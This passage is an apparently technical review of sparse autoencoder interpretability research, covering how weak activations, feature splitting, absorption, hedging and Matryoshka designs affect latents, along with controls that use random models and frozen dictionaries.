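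A single weak activation has little effect, but a latent's weak activations can have a large combined effect. In the example with 20,000 activations, those above half the maximum make up 0.7 per cent of the total. They account for 4 per cent of the latent's summed strength and about 12 per cent of its summed squared strength, which is closer to what matters for reconstruction error. Weak activations would therefore have more combined influence than strong ones. The Arabic latent is different because most of its summed strength is on Arabic text. Whether it is safe to ignore a latent's weak activations depends on how its activation strengths are distributed, so the distribution is worth reporting for each latent.

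In a reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a commenter says that removing small activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. Later computations may use a latent's weak activations for something other than its named concept. In the worst case, a concept such as deception might be represented only by the weak activations of several latents with harmless names. The commenter mentions one piece of evidence against this. When Templeton and colleagues pushed the code-error latent to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the error. This suggests that the latent matters for errors in code, but its weak activations could still have other uses.

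If weak activations are mostly noise, setting them to zero should make latents more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report that it can. For Llama Scope, after training, He and colleagues replace TopK with a JumpReLU threshold, which also sets weak activations to zero.

Like a more negative bias, a higher threshold removes correct activations as well as incorrect ones. In the interference example, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.25 increases specificity from 3 to 87 per cent but reduces sensitivity from 90 to 21 per cent.

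### Detection and fuzzing scores

Many current evaluations ask yes-or-no questions instead of having a model predict activation strengths. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used two such tests from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and decides whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees a highlighted token and decides whether the latent is active there.

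Quirke and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to explain each latent from 40 activating passages of 256 tokens, drawn from all ten deciles of activation strength. They then tested the explanation on 50 more activating passages, also drawn by decile, and 50 random passages without an activation. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones in both the sampling and the score. A correlation over top and random fragments, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, gives weak activations much less influence.

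The score for each test is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of activating examples the judge correctly identifies, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of non-activating examples it wrongly accepts. Precision and recall here describe the judge's answers, so their usual relation to the latent is reversed. The judge's recall is the share of activating examples that fit the explanation, which corresponds to the latent's specificity. The judge's precision is closer to the latent's sensitivity, because it falls when text fits the explanation but the latent is inactive.

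Random non-activating passages make the second part of the test too easy. One latent that Quirke and colleagues examined had perfect scores on both tests, with an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants. Its activations fit the explanation, but it was inactive on several other uses of these words. A random passage is unlikely to contain "search", so the test rarely checked for this. The researchers suggest that non-activating examples with similar meanings might have revealed the problem.

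Sampling by decile also shows where an explanation stops fitting. Quirke and colleagues describe a latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, that fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven deciles. In the bottom three, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code. About 70 per cent of its activations are therefore in the expected kind of text. This is a much higher share than the estimate for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, although both latents would seem well explained if judged only by their top examples.

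### Binary autoencoders

Quirke and colleagues tried to solve the problem by removing differences in strength. Their binary autoencoders keep the k largest activations on each token, as TopK does, and then change every positive one to 1. Activations of 9 and 0.5 both become 1, so the reconstruction is a constant vector plus the directions of the active latents, each with weight 1.

Restricting a latent's activation to 0 or 1 should discourage it from firing when its direction is only weakly present. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount s of the latent's direction, which has length one. If the latent is inactive, the squared error along that direction is s². If it is active, the error is (1 − s)². Firing therefore reduces the error only if s is above 1/2. An ordinary latent, whose activation can take any non-negative value, can reduce the error by firing weakly at any positive s, including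 when s comes from an unrelated feature.

As in a gated autoencoder, the step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. These transcoders also had a direct linear path from input to output. They trained binary and ordinary versions on SmolLM2-135M with several values of k, repeating each run three times, and explained 100 latents from each of four layers.

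When every latent counted equally, binary latents had fuzzing scores at least as high as ordinary ones at every layer and every k. But binary autoencoders harmed the language model's predictions more than ordinary ones did when their outputs replaced the MLP's. Some of this extra harm is unsurprising, because an autoencoder that cannot vary a latent's strength has less information for matching its target.

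The binary versions also had more latents that fired extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, with no recognisable pattern, whereas no latent in the ordinary version was active on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues therefore weighted each latent's score by how often it fired, so the result describes the latent behind a typical activation rather than a typical latent in the dictionary.

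Average F1 can change greatly when latents are weighted by how often they fire. Suppose 99 latents each fire on one token in 1,000 and have an F1 of 0.9, while one fires on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The unweighted average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.57. On SmolLM2-135M, weighting removed the advantage of the binary latents, and ordinary latents often scored slightly higher.

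Quirke and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that training moved the information once held in weak activations into the frequent, uninterpretable latents. If so, polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, because removing it from one place makes it appear in another. They don't recommend binary autoencoders for most purposes.

Their results on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, are more favourable to the binary design:

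| Score | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary latents did better even after weighting. There was only one training run of each kind, so this isn't enough to overturn the results from the smaller model, but it weakens the case that the trade-off is unavoidable. Training problems may also explain part of the pattern. Some of the dictionaries had many dead latents, and binary autoencoders almost collapsed when trained with Adam, so they needed a different optimiser.

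Another experiment tested whether interpretable latents have a larger effect on the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with roughly equal numbers of activations, and switched off one group at a time. The effect on predictions was similar for all but two groups, both of which had very high scores. Latents with poor explanations therefore contributed about as much per activation as most of those with better ones, so researchers cannot dismiss them as noise.

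The exact activation strength of a latent may be useful for features that vary by degree, such as the intensity of a complaint, but unnecessary for yes-or-no features, such as whether a token is in Arabic script. Quirke and colleagues propose dictionaries with both binary and continuous latents, in proportions determined by training.

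## When latents become too specific

A latent can fit its description at every activation strength and still cover only part of the concept a reader has in mind. This happens more often as dictionaries grow. A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary may have several narrower latents in a larger one, each covering some of the cases. Researchers call this feature splitting. The three apostrophe latents that Cunningham and colleagues found are probably an example.

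### From one latent to over a hundred

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same model. The smallest had one base64 latent, the next had three, and the largest had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded its top examples and found that they contained ordinary text, unlike the top examples for the other two.

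Latents for the word "the" split much further. In the smallest dictionary, the latent for "the" in mathematical text favoured general terms such as "remainder" and "theorem" as the next token. The 16,384-latent dictionary had separate latents for "the" in machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and gravitational physics ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). One of the team's larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

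Splitting also explains why small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" that begins a word. These latents are odd because a model has little need for MLP neurons to detect one token; it can learn what usually follows a token without them. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents for different contexts, with different effects on the next-token prediction. The small dictionary had apparently combined them. The splits do not form a neat tree, though, since latents from one dictionary can both divide and merge in the next.

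### No single right size

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. Leask and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that autoencoders find a complete list of basic units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They used one technique to test whether the list is complete and another to test whether its units are basic.

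The first technique, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improve the smaller dictionary's performance when added, so they must carry information that it lacked. Others can only replace latents in the smaller dictionary that behave similarly. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and there is no evidence that the larger one is complete.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. If a dictionary grows from 30,000 latents to 60,000, then 20,000 of them represent new concepts, and the other 40,000 cover the concepts that the original 30,000 covered. On this estimate, two-thirds of the added capacity goes to new concepts and one-third to splitting old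 ones.

The second technique trains another autoencoder on the dictionary's directions, which breaks many latents down into combinations of more general ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) mentions an example from an earlier post on the method, in which a latent for Einstein was broken down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary are not basic, but weaker evidence that the pieces are basic, because researchers also choose the size of the second autoencoder.

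Sparsity can also produce latents for combinations of features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes independently. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and shape has 20 latents, two of which are active for a red triangle. A dictionary with 100 latents can have one for every combination, so only one is active for a red triangle. The second dictionary gives a sparser code that is just as accurate, but it has no latent for "red".

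Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either look for basic units by other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. Choosing a size to suit the task is reasonable when narrow latents are as easy to recognise as broad ones, but it works less well when a latent looks broad and is actually narrow.

### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for a general property can stop firing on particular cases that have a more specific latent in the dictionary. They call this feature absorption. In ordinary splitting, a latent for words that begin with L might divide into one for capitals and one for lower case, and the split is visible to anyone who inspects the two. In absorption, the general latent still appears to represent the whole property, even though it misses some cases.

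"A is for Absorption" uses a task with a known answer, naming the first letter of a word, to study how latents become too specific. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the hidden state at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on these hidden states. They then searched the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the classifier's.

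Chanin and colleagues found clear first-letter latents, but these did not match the classifier's F1 score in any dictionary. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

In one dictionary for layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state.

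Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the classifier's direction from the "short" latent, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore still used the general first-letter feature for "short", but the dictionary represented it in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

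The absorption rate measures how often this happens. It is the fraction of the words the classifier got right that count as absorbed. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for the letter are inactive, and a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer and points at least slightly in the classifier's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including those they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40. The method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. However, the rates may be lower outside spelling, which is an unusually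 strict hierarchy. "Short" always begins with S, whereas most relations between concepts in ordinary text have exceptions.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. In a simplified model, the hidden state for "sand" is s, and the hidden state for "short" is s + h. A dictionary with one latent for each direction is easy to interpret. Training can do better on its own terms by changing the second latent's direction to (s + h)/√2, which also has length one:

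| Word | Hidden state | Coefficients with separate latents | Coefficients after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | s + h | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. In the dictionary with the merged latent, the L1 norm for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1. Nothing gets worse for "sand", so this dictionary always has the lower loss.

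A linear encoder with a ReLU can produce the new code. If the general latent's encoder direction is s − h, its activation is 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly s, so anyone who inspected only that direction would miss that the encoder excludes "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove that gradual absorption also pays. In their version, the general latent reads along s − δh, and the specific latent's direction is h + δs, where δ rises from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If a share q of tokens have both features and a share r have only the general one, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

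q(2 − δ) + r

For a token with both the general and the specific feature, the L1 norm of the code is 2 − δ, where δ is the degree of absorption. This norm falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ grows from 0 to 1, so gradient descent on it has no stopping point before full absorption. This calculation allows the specific latent's direction to become longer than one. If all directions have length one, the norm is instead 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

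Feature absorption does not require an L1 penalty. A BatchTopK autoencoder also absorbed features in experiments, because using one latent instead of two leaves another free to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

Autoencoders trained on four artificial features recovered them perfectly when all four occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the general feature's latent failed to fire when both were present. If the general feature varied in strength, absorption was only partial. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22, and when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, it did not fire at all. The specific feature's latent also adds the general feature, always in a fixed ratio, so the general latent supplies only the rest. A weak activation can therefore be correct, which complicates attempts to make latents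 more specific by discarding weak activations.

### Specific latents with low sensitivity

Absorption lowers a latent's sensitivity but not its specificity, since every token on which the latent still fires has the property. Suppose a property occurs on 1,000 tokens and narrower latents absorb 700 of them. The general latent fires on the other 300 and nowhere else, so its specificity is 100 per cent and its sensitivity is 30 per cent. Inspecting the examples that activate it won't reveal the problem, because the 700 missed tokens aren't among them.

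*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a way to look for cases where a latent should fire but doesn't. For each latent, Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 passages that activated it, ten of them among the strongest, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. The method uses no written description of the latent, because a description that is too broad would make a good latent look insensitive.

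They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million latents. Among 1,347 latents whose explanations scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and only 23 (under 2 per cent) fired on no more than a fifth. These 23 latents are easy to explain but miss most of the text that seems to fit their explanations.

Low scores could mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages, so the researchers asked people to compare new passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. The judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failures as unrelated, so unsuitable passages are unlikely to explain the low scores.

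Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries widen. In Gemma Scope, latents in dictionaries of a million miss, on average, about twice the share of suitable passages that latents in dictionaries of 65,000 do. Smaller dictionaries of seven different designs showed the same decline, and differences in how often the latents fire did not explain it.

These averages are compatible with an absorption rate near one-half because the two methods detect different gaps. If a latent for S misses only a few dozen common words, ten new passages may well include none of them. The test also covered only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on most of their examples after the researchers shortened them. These requirements ruled out 79 per cent of latents in the widest dictionaries. Rare latents and those that depend on long contexts could be more or less sensitive than the ones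 that passed.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller ones. Their main version has sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions:

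loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ uses the first 6,144, and so on. (An extra term discourages dead latents.) The first latents have to reconstruct every hidden state without the later ones, so they tend to represent general features, and the later ones can represent more specific features.

In the example of "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S". If that latent fires, the dictionary reconstructs s and leaves an error of 1. If it does not fire because a later latent has absorbed the word, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The loss now penalizes a gap in the general latent, which the ordinary loss does not.

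On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. Matryoshka dictionaries were also better at isolating a concept so that the researchers could remove it without affecting others. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once there was a latent for that name. A Matryoshka dictionary had a latent for "Lily" and another that fired on all female names, including "Lily".

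The drawbacks were that the reconstructions explained 70 per cent of the variance in the hidden states instead of 72 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. When the reconstructions replaced the hidden states, the model's predictions were about as good as with other designs, at least at higher L0.

Automated interpretability scores for the two kinds of dictionary were about equal despite the tenfold difference in absorption, so such scores are evidently a poor measure of whether a general latent has gaps. In the 2025 sensitivity tests, Matryoshka latents also became less sensitive as dictionaries widened, despite their nested loss. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

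### Feature hedging

The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka autoencoder has too few latents for all the features, which causes a different error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has no room for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents for correlated features. This mixing lowers the reconstruction error, as it does when L0 is too low, so a stronger sparsity penalty often does not help.

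The simplest case has one latent and two features at right angles, a parent p and a child c. The child is present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences and never appears without it. Pointing the latent along roughly p + 0.24c, instead of p alone, lowers the average squared error per occurrence of the parent from 0.20 to 0.15. The trained latent was this kind of mixture.

To detect hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a new feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The old latents' directions changed in this way, by more than chance would explain. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and much milder in wider ones, but it persisted even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets took the largest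 component from a latent for "rel", an attribute often used to link to style sheets.

Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption increases hedging. Absorption reduces a general latent's sensitivity because the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature. Hedging adds part of another feature to the latent's encoder, so the latent could fire when only that other feature is present, which would reduce its specificity.

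The errors also have opposite signs. Absorption subtracts the child from the general latent's encoder, as in s − h, and hedging adds it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore balanced them by giving the smaller dictionaries in a Matryoshka autoencoder less weight in the loss. With artificial data, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two errors almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka design on three measures, including feature splitting. On one test of removing unwanted correlations, results were better with heavier weights on the small dictionaries, and they could not explain why. They don't expect any single set of weights to suit every latent, because the best balance depends on how often each child accompanies its parent.

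### Masked training

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead. They replace a random 30 per cent of the tokens in each text with "..." before the language model processes it, then train the autoencoder on the resulting hidden states. This is meant to break up common word combinations, so that the training data contains fewer regularities for the autoencoder to exploit.

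They added masking to Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents. Their absorption score runs the other way from the absorption rate, so a higher score means less absorption:

| Model | Masking | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | No | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
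| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries and made absorption slightly worse for Gemma at an L0 of 80 or 160. It worsened reconstruction only slightly at an L0 of 20, where explained variance fell from 72.2 to 71.3 per cent for Pythia and from 53.5 to 53.1 per cent for Gemma. At an L0 of 160, explained variance rose. Masking half of the tokens reduced absorption further on Pythia but lowered explained variance to 69.5 per cent. Masking also helped classifiers that used the latents transfer somewhat better to unfamiliar data, although classifiers trained directly on the hidden states still did better.

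Narayanaswamy and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also test only narrow dictionaries, although absorption is worst in wide ones. Their proposed mechanism is questionable too, at least for spelling. Masking the words around "short" changes its context, but "short" still always begins with S, so the regularity that leads to absorption remains. Masking may help for some other reason, such as making the training data more varied.

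### Real distinctions and missing generalities

Splitting might reflect a real hierarchy in the model's concepts, or it might be an artefact of the loss. The best evidence for a real hierarchy is that narrow latents differ in their effects on the model's output as well as in what activates them. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder was not trained on the model's predictions, yet its latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in physics make different nouns more likely to come next. Their latent for digits in base64 makes another digit unlikely to come next, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. If these distinctions were artefacts of the loss, they would be unlikely to match the model's behaviour so well.

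But the effects would also differ if a latent for "the" in algebra were merely the sum of a feature for "the" and a feature for algebra. As the red triangle shows, a sparse dictionary would merge the two anyway. A stricter test would compare the narrow latent's effect on the model with the combined effects of the two general features. If they match, the narrow latent is only shorthand for the two features. If the narrow latent has an effect that the sum lacks, the model uses the combination as a separate feature. This is quite possible in Bricken and colleagues' data, since their dictionaries describe MLP neurons, and a ReLU can activate for two things together when it would not activate for either alone.

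The evidence that the loss is responsible is much clearer for absorption. The autoencoder creates gaps even in artificial data that has none, as the derivation predicts, and the nested loss removes most of the gaps without any change to the language model. For "short", the language model demonstrably uses the general feature even though the general latent is inactive. Bussmann and colleagues argue from such results that a short-sighted training objective causes these problems and that they are not fundamental to the method. That seems right for absorption, but hedging and the continuing decline in sensitivity suggest that fixing one part of the objective can leave other problems in place or even create new ones.

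People using a dictionary may mistakenly treat an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent. A latent for deceptive text may fire only on deception but still miss every kind of deception that has its own narrower latent. Checking for these misses requires examples of the concept collected without using the latent's activations, as in the first-letter experiment.

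## Whether the latents belong to the model

A latent that fires only on Arabic script could have three origins. The language model may have learned to represent Arabic script. The pattern may instead come from the text, since any network that passes on the identity of its input tokens keeps Arabic tokens distinguishable from others. Or the match may be a coincidence, because some of the autoencoder's tens of thousands of latents will match a recognisable category whatever the data look like.

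Where latents come from matters for some claims about them and not for others. Latents are readable if a short description predicts when they fire, wherever they come from. They are the model's own units only if the model learned them and computes with them. They are useful if they do a job better than simpler methods. A result can be strong evidence against one of these claims without weakening the other two.

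### Models with random weights

An untrained model makes a good control because it has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues built a similar control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. They trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model, and most of its latents responded to single tokens. Latents that respond to context, such as one for "the" in abstract algebra, therefore seem to depend on what the model learned.

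Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with an expansion ratio of 64 and 32 active latents per token, for five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
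- a model with random weights that kept the trained vectors for input and output tokens;
- the model as it was before its training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and used them in the fuzzing test. In Pythia-6.9B, latents from the trained model and from the three random models scored about equally well. Only the version with noise as its input scored close to chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar, and training the autoencoders on ten times as much data did not change these results in the two models where the researchers tried it.

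The strongest examples for a latent from layer 20 of a fully random Pythia-6.9B include "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so the latent detects the token "Stark" whatever the word means. Llama's explanation, about people or entities with authority over something, did not identify this pattern. Another latent fires on "Christian" both in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in a phrase about Christian leaders.

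Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on a given token, the entropy −Σ p ln p is 0 for a latent that fires only on "Stark" and about 2.1 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it tended to be lower, and latents did not become more complex in later layers. The random models' latents had worse explanations the more tokens they covered, while some of the trained model's latents fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

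The two studies are therefore more compatible than their main results suggest. A latent that always fires on the same word is very easy to explain, so a dictionary full of such latents can score well on average, but anyone who looks through it, as Bricken and colleagues did, will notice how simple they are. Model size also matters. Random models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between them and trained models narrowed at larger sizes, whereas Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer. The choice of activations may also contribute. The residual stream is a sum that includes each token's starting vector, even when everything added to it is random, whereas Bricken and colleagues used MLP neurons.

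A random network can have interpretable hidden states if its input vectors are already sparse sums of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z lists their strengths. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, which remain sparse, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP and found that its outputs allowed sparser codes than its inputs at the same accuracy. Random layers may therefore add some sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full transformer.

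This result leaves intact the claim that latents are readable, but it removes an argument that they are the model's own units, because a high average score no longer implies that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues note that they have not shown the latents of trained models to be equally trivial. They also mention a control with a different result, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in chess-playing models with trained weights than in those with random ones. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare in the input itself, but a concept such as a knight fork need not be, so a random network cannot simply pass the concept along.

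### Dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained language model but deliberately weakens the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

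When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. When the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

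The autoencoders could explain much of the variance while missing most of the features because they recovered the common features almost exclusively. With these frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. The task is also far harder than Conjecture's 2022 experiment, in which an autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely. The number of dimensions that sparse recovery needs scales with K log(N/K), which is about 23 for Conjecture's 256-dimensional data and about 101 for the 100-dimensional data here.

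But the equal-frequency task was solvable, because TopK solved it. The other three designs reached a respectable explained variance with the wrong directions, so explained variance is not proof that a dictionary is right. TopK also did best on data from *SynthSAEBench*, which has more realistic correlations between features. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on L0, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

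For real hidden states, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not learn properly, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
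- In the soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction has to remain at least 0.8.

These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, with two stricter limits on the soft-frozen decoder:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
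| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant latent. Causal editing copies selected latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

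Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, while the frozen decoder does much worse on editing. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. It would be fairer to say that the baselines nearly match trained autoencoders on some measures.

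The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction r can become 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any direction at right angles to r, and its similarity with f is then 0.6. That is nearly thirty times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. If four latents each have the learned part 0.6f and their random parts are unrelated, the sum of their directions is even closer to f, with a similarity of 0.83.

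Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one starting direction lying within the limit of a given feature is about 5 in 10³¹⁶. This shows that no latent can point exactly along an arbitrary feature. It doesn't show that the latents have learned nothing about the feature, since a latent can reach most of the similarity that would count as a match in many papers. Even at a limit of 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

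The encoder determines when a latent fires, and training could adjust it freely in both decoder baselines. A latent whose encoder detects deadlines will fire on deadlines and get a good explanation, even if its dictionary direction is half random. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of readability, because what triggers each latent is then random apart from its threshold. The frozen-encoder baseline did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 finding that random directions were much harder to explain than trained latents in early layers.

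The probing result is more damaging, because a fixed random dictionary came within 0.03 of a trained one. The random directions were not entirely arbitrary, since the researchers drew them to have the same covariance as real hidden states. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the best one for a given concept will often do fairly well by luck. The trained autoencoder's advantage was somewhat larger with five latents, at 0.849 against 0.797.

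The editing scores also need careful interpretation, because they average how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5, since it would always fail on the first measure and always succeed on the second. By that standard, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is only slightly better than doing nothing. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so we can learn little about either the autoencoders or the baselines from their close agreement in those layers.

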